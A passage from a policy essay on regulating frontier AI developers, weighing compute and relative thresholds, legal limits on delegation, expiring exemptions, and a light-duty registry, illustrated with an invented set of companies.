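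A filter at 10^25 operations followed by capability tests would also find all ten cases if the tests were accurate, and evaluators would have to assess 17 cases over the three years.

### Predictability and delegation

Companies object that a moving threshold makes planning hard. For example, Birch leaves the scope of the relative threshold in year 2 without changing anything. It would have stayed in scope if Alder had trained with 2 × 10^27 operations instead of 2.5 × 10^27.

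A law can reduce this uncertainty by publishing each year's threshold in advance and applying it to every training run that begins that year. US merger regulators announce their new thresholds every January. Arnold and Bernardo also recommend notice, a chance to comment and limits on how far officials can change the scope. These measures work less well for a capability test, because a developer can know the rule and still not be able to predict its model's result.

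Moving thresholds can also raise a constitutional objection, because a legislature can delegate only a limited amount of its power. Congress could probably meet this objection by explicitly delegating the power to change a named threshold. A formula delegates even less, since the legislature chooses the rule and only the facts change.

The legal risk is greater if a private body controls the facts that move the threshold. In 2017 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court struck down part of a workers' compensation law that required doctors to use the latest edition of an American Medical Association guide. The association could have changed the legal standard by publishing a new edition. An AI law tied to the latest version of a private benchmark could face the same objection in some states. The legislature could avoid this by naming one version, or by having an agency decide whether to adopt each update.

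Arnold and Bernardo would address fears of overreach with a purpose clause, a sentence in the law that limits future updates. Their example would let an official cover only models that either are the most advanced in some field or substantially increase a named risk. The second criterion could cover a dangerous model from a small company. California's instructions to its reviewers include no similar criterion.

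### What happens if nobody acts

Lawmakers can also choose what happens if nobody makes a decision later. For example, they can write an exemption that expires unless the legislature renews it. California's exemption for developers with revenue of up to $500 million has no end date. If it had been set to expire in 2030, its supporters would have had to pass a new bill to keep it.

The EU has given existing chemicals and older general-purpose AI models exemptions that expire. In the United States, newly listed companies lose their exemption from the internal-control audit after at most five years. Giving each company its own period means that the whole group has no shared deadline to lobby to extend. An end date guarantees little when the beneficiaries are powerful. For example, the EU has repeatedly extended its exemption for long-haul flights.

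Another option is to let the scope widen unless somebody blocks the change. Changes to the EU compute threshold work this way once the Commission has adopted them. In the US, a change like this would be harder for Congress to block. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision on its own. Congress would have to pass a measure through both chambers and either get the president's signature or override the president's veto. A later administration could still reverse an agency's decision to lower the threshold.

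Lawmakers can also place light duties on developers just below the main threshold. Toner and Fist suggest a registry in which developers of frontier models report each model's training compute, test results and security practices. They hope a small office running the registry could build the expertise for stricter regulation later. The registry would also suit smaller models.

Parts of this idea are already law. The American state laws include a lighter tier of duties, though it still starts at 10^26 operations, and the EU requires documentation for general-purpose models below its systemic-risk threshold.

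In the invented example, a duty to register every run above 10^25 operations would have alerted the regulator to Elm and Fir in year 1 and to Dogwood in year 2, at least a year before their models became dangerous. Officials would have had time to examine the models and decide whether to extend the heavier duties, though registration would not have made the models safer.
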